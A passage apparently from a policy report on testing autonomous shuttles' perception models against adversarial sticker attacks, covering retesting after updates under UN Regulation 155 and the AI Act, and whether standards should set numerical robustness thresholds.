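Replaying old attacks isn't enough to detect whether an update has made the shuttle less secure. Suppose stickers designed for the old model fool it in 20% of approaches and fool the new model in 2%. If testers redesign the stickers for the new model and succeed in 25% of approaches, the new model is less secure than the old one, even though the original stickers fool it a tenth as often.

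Under Regulation 155, a carmaker must notify the approval authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance. The authority can accept the change or require a further assessment and test report. A carmaker that hasn't retested its perception model after an update may not know whether it must report the update. The regulation also requires a report at least once a year that the protection still works, but a company that updates its model monthly releases 12 versions between annual reports.

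The Dutch proposal would ease the burden on authorities, which can't repeat a full approval every month. Auditing a company's process is a reasonable way to find out whether it retests at all, but it doesn't show whether the model withstood a strong attack. Many of the image defences that were later broken came from careful teams that had tested them.

A workable compromise would be to match the tests to what changed in each version. The company could replay its saved attacks on every version and run new adaptive attacks in simulation whenever the weights change. It could repeat the track tests with newly printed stickers after a change to the sensors, detector design, tracker, planner or fallback, or whenever the simulated results get worse. Independent testers should check some updates without warning, so the company can't prepare only the versions it expects them to examine.

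### Whether a standard should set a numerical threshold

No standard or regulation discussed here seems to set a minimum figure for adversarial robustness. Regulation 155 requires "appropriate and sufficient" testing but gives no number. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy but sets no minimum for accuracy under attack. Sidley notes that the new global rules also avoid a single performance metric.

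Suppliers can currently choose the attack, the attack budget and the pass mark, so buyers can't easily compare competing systems. A common numerical threshold would make comparison easier, give approval authorities clear grounds for refusing a weak system, and give carmakers a target before they spend years on development.

The main objection is that robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. If a standard had required 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence would have passed, although stronger attacks later broke it. A model's score may also be a poor predictor of the vehicle's behaviour. In the earlier stop-sign simulations, two attacks each caused miss rates of about 70%, but at the same speed only one made the car cross the line, so a limit on missed frames wouldn't have distinguished them.

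Developers might also design for the tested sticker size and neglect slightly larger ones. A threshold that today's systems can meet may be too low to protect anyone, while a higher one could bar vehicles that would prevent many ordinary crashes.

These objections are strong against a minimum robust accuracy for models, but weaker against a threshold for the vehicle that also specifies how much effort the testers must put into the attack. For example, a standard could give an independent team the model's weights and four weeks to design stickers within a stated budget, then require the vehicle to complete 300 approaches without a violation in each set of conditions. The required effort would have to rise as attacks improve, and the four weeks would be an arbitrary choice at first. The UN forum, whose new regulations deliberately rely on safety cases, is unlikely to adopt such a rule soon.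 A city that buys shuttles can write the same test into the purchase contract without waiting for a regulation.
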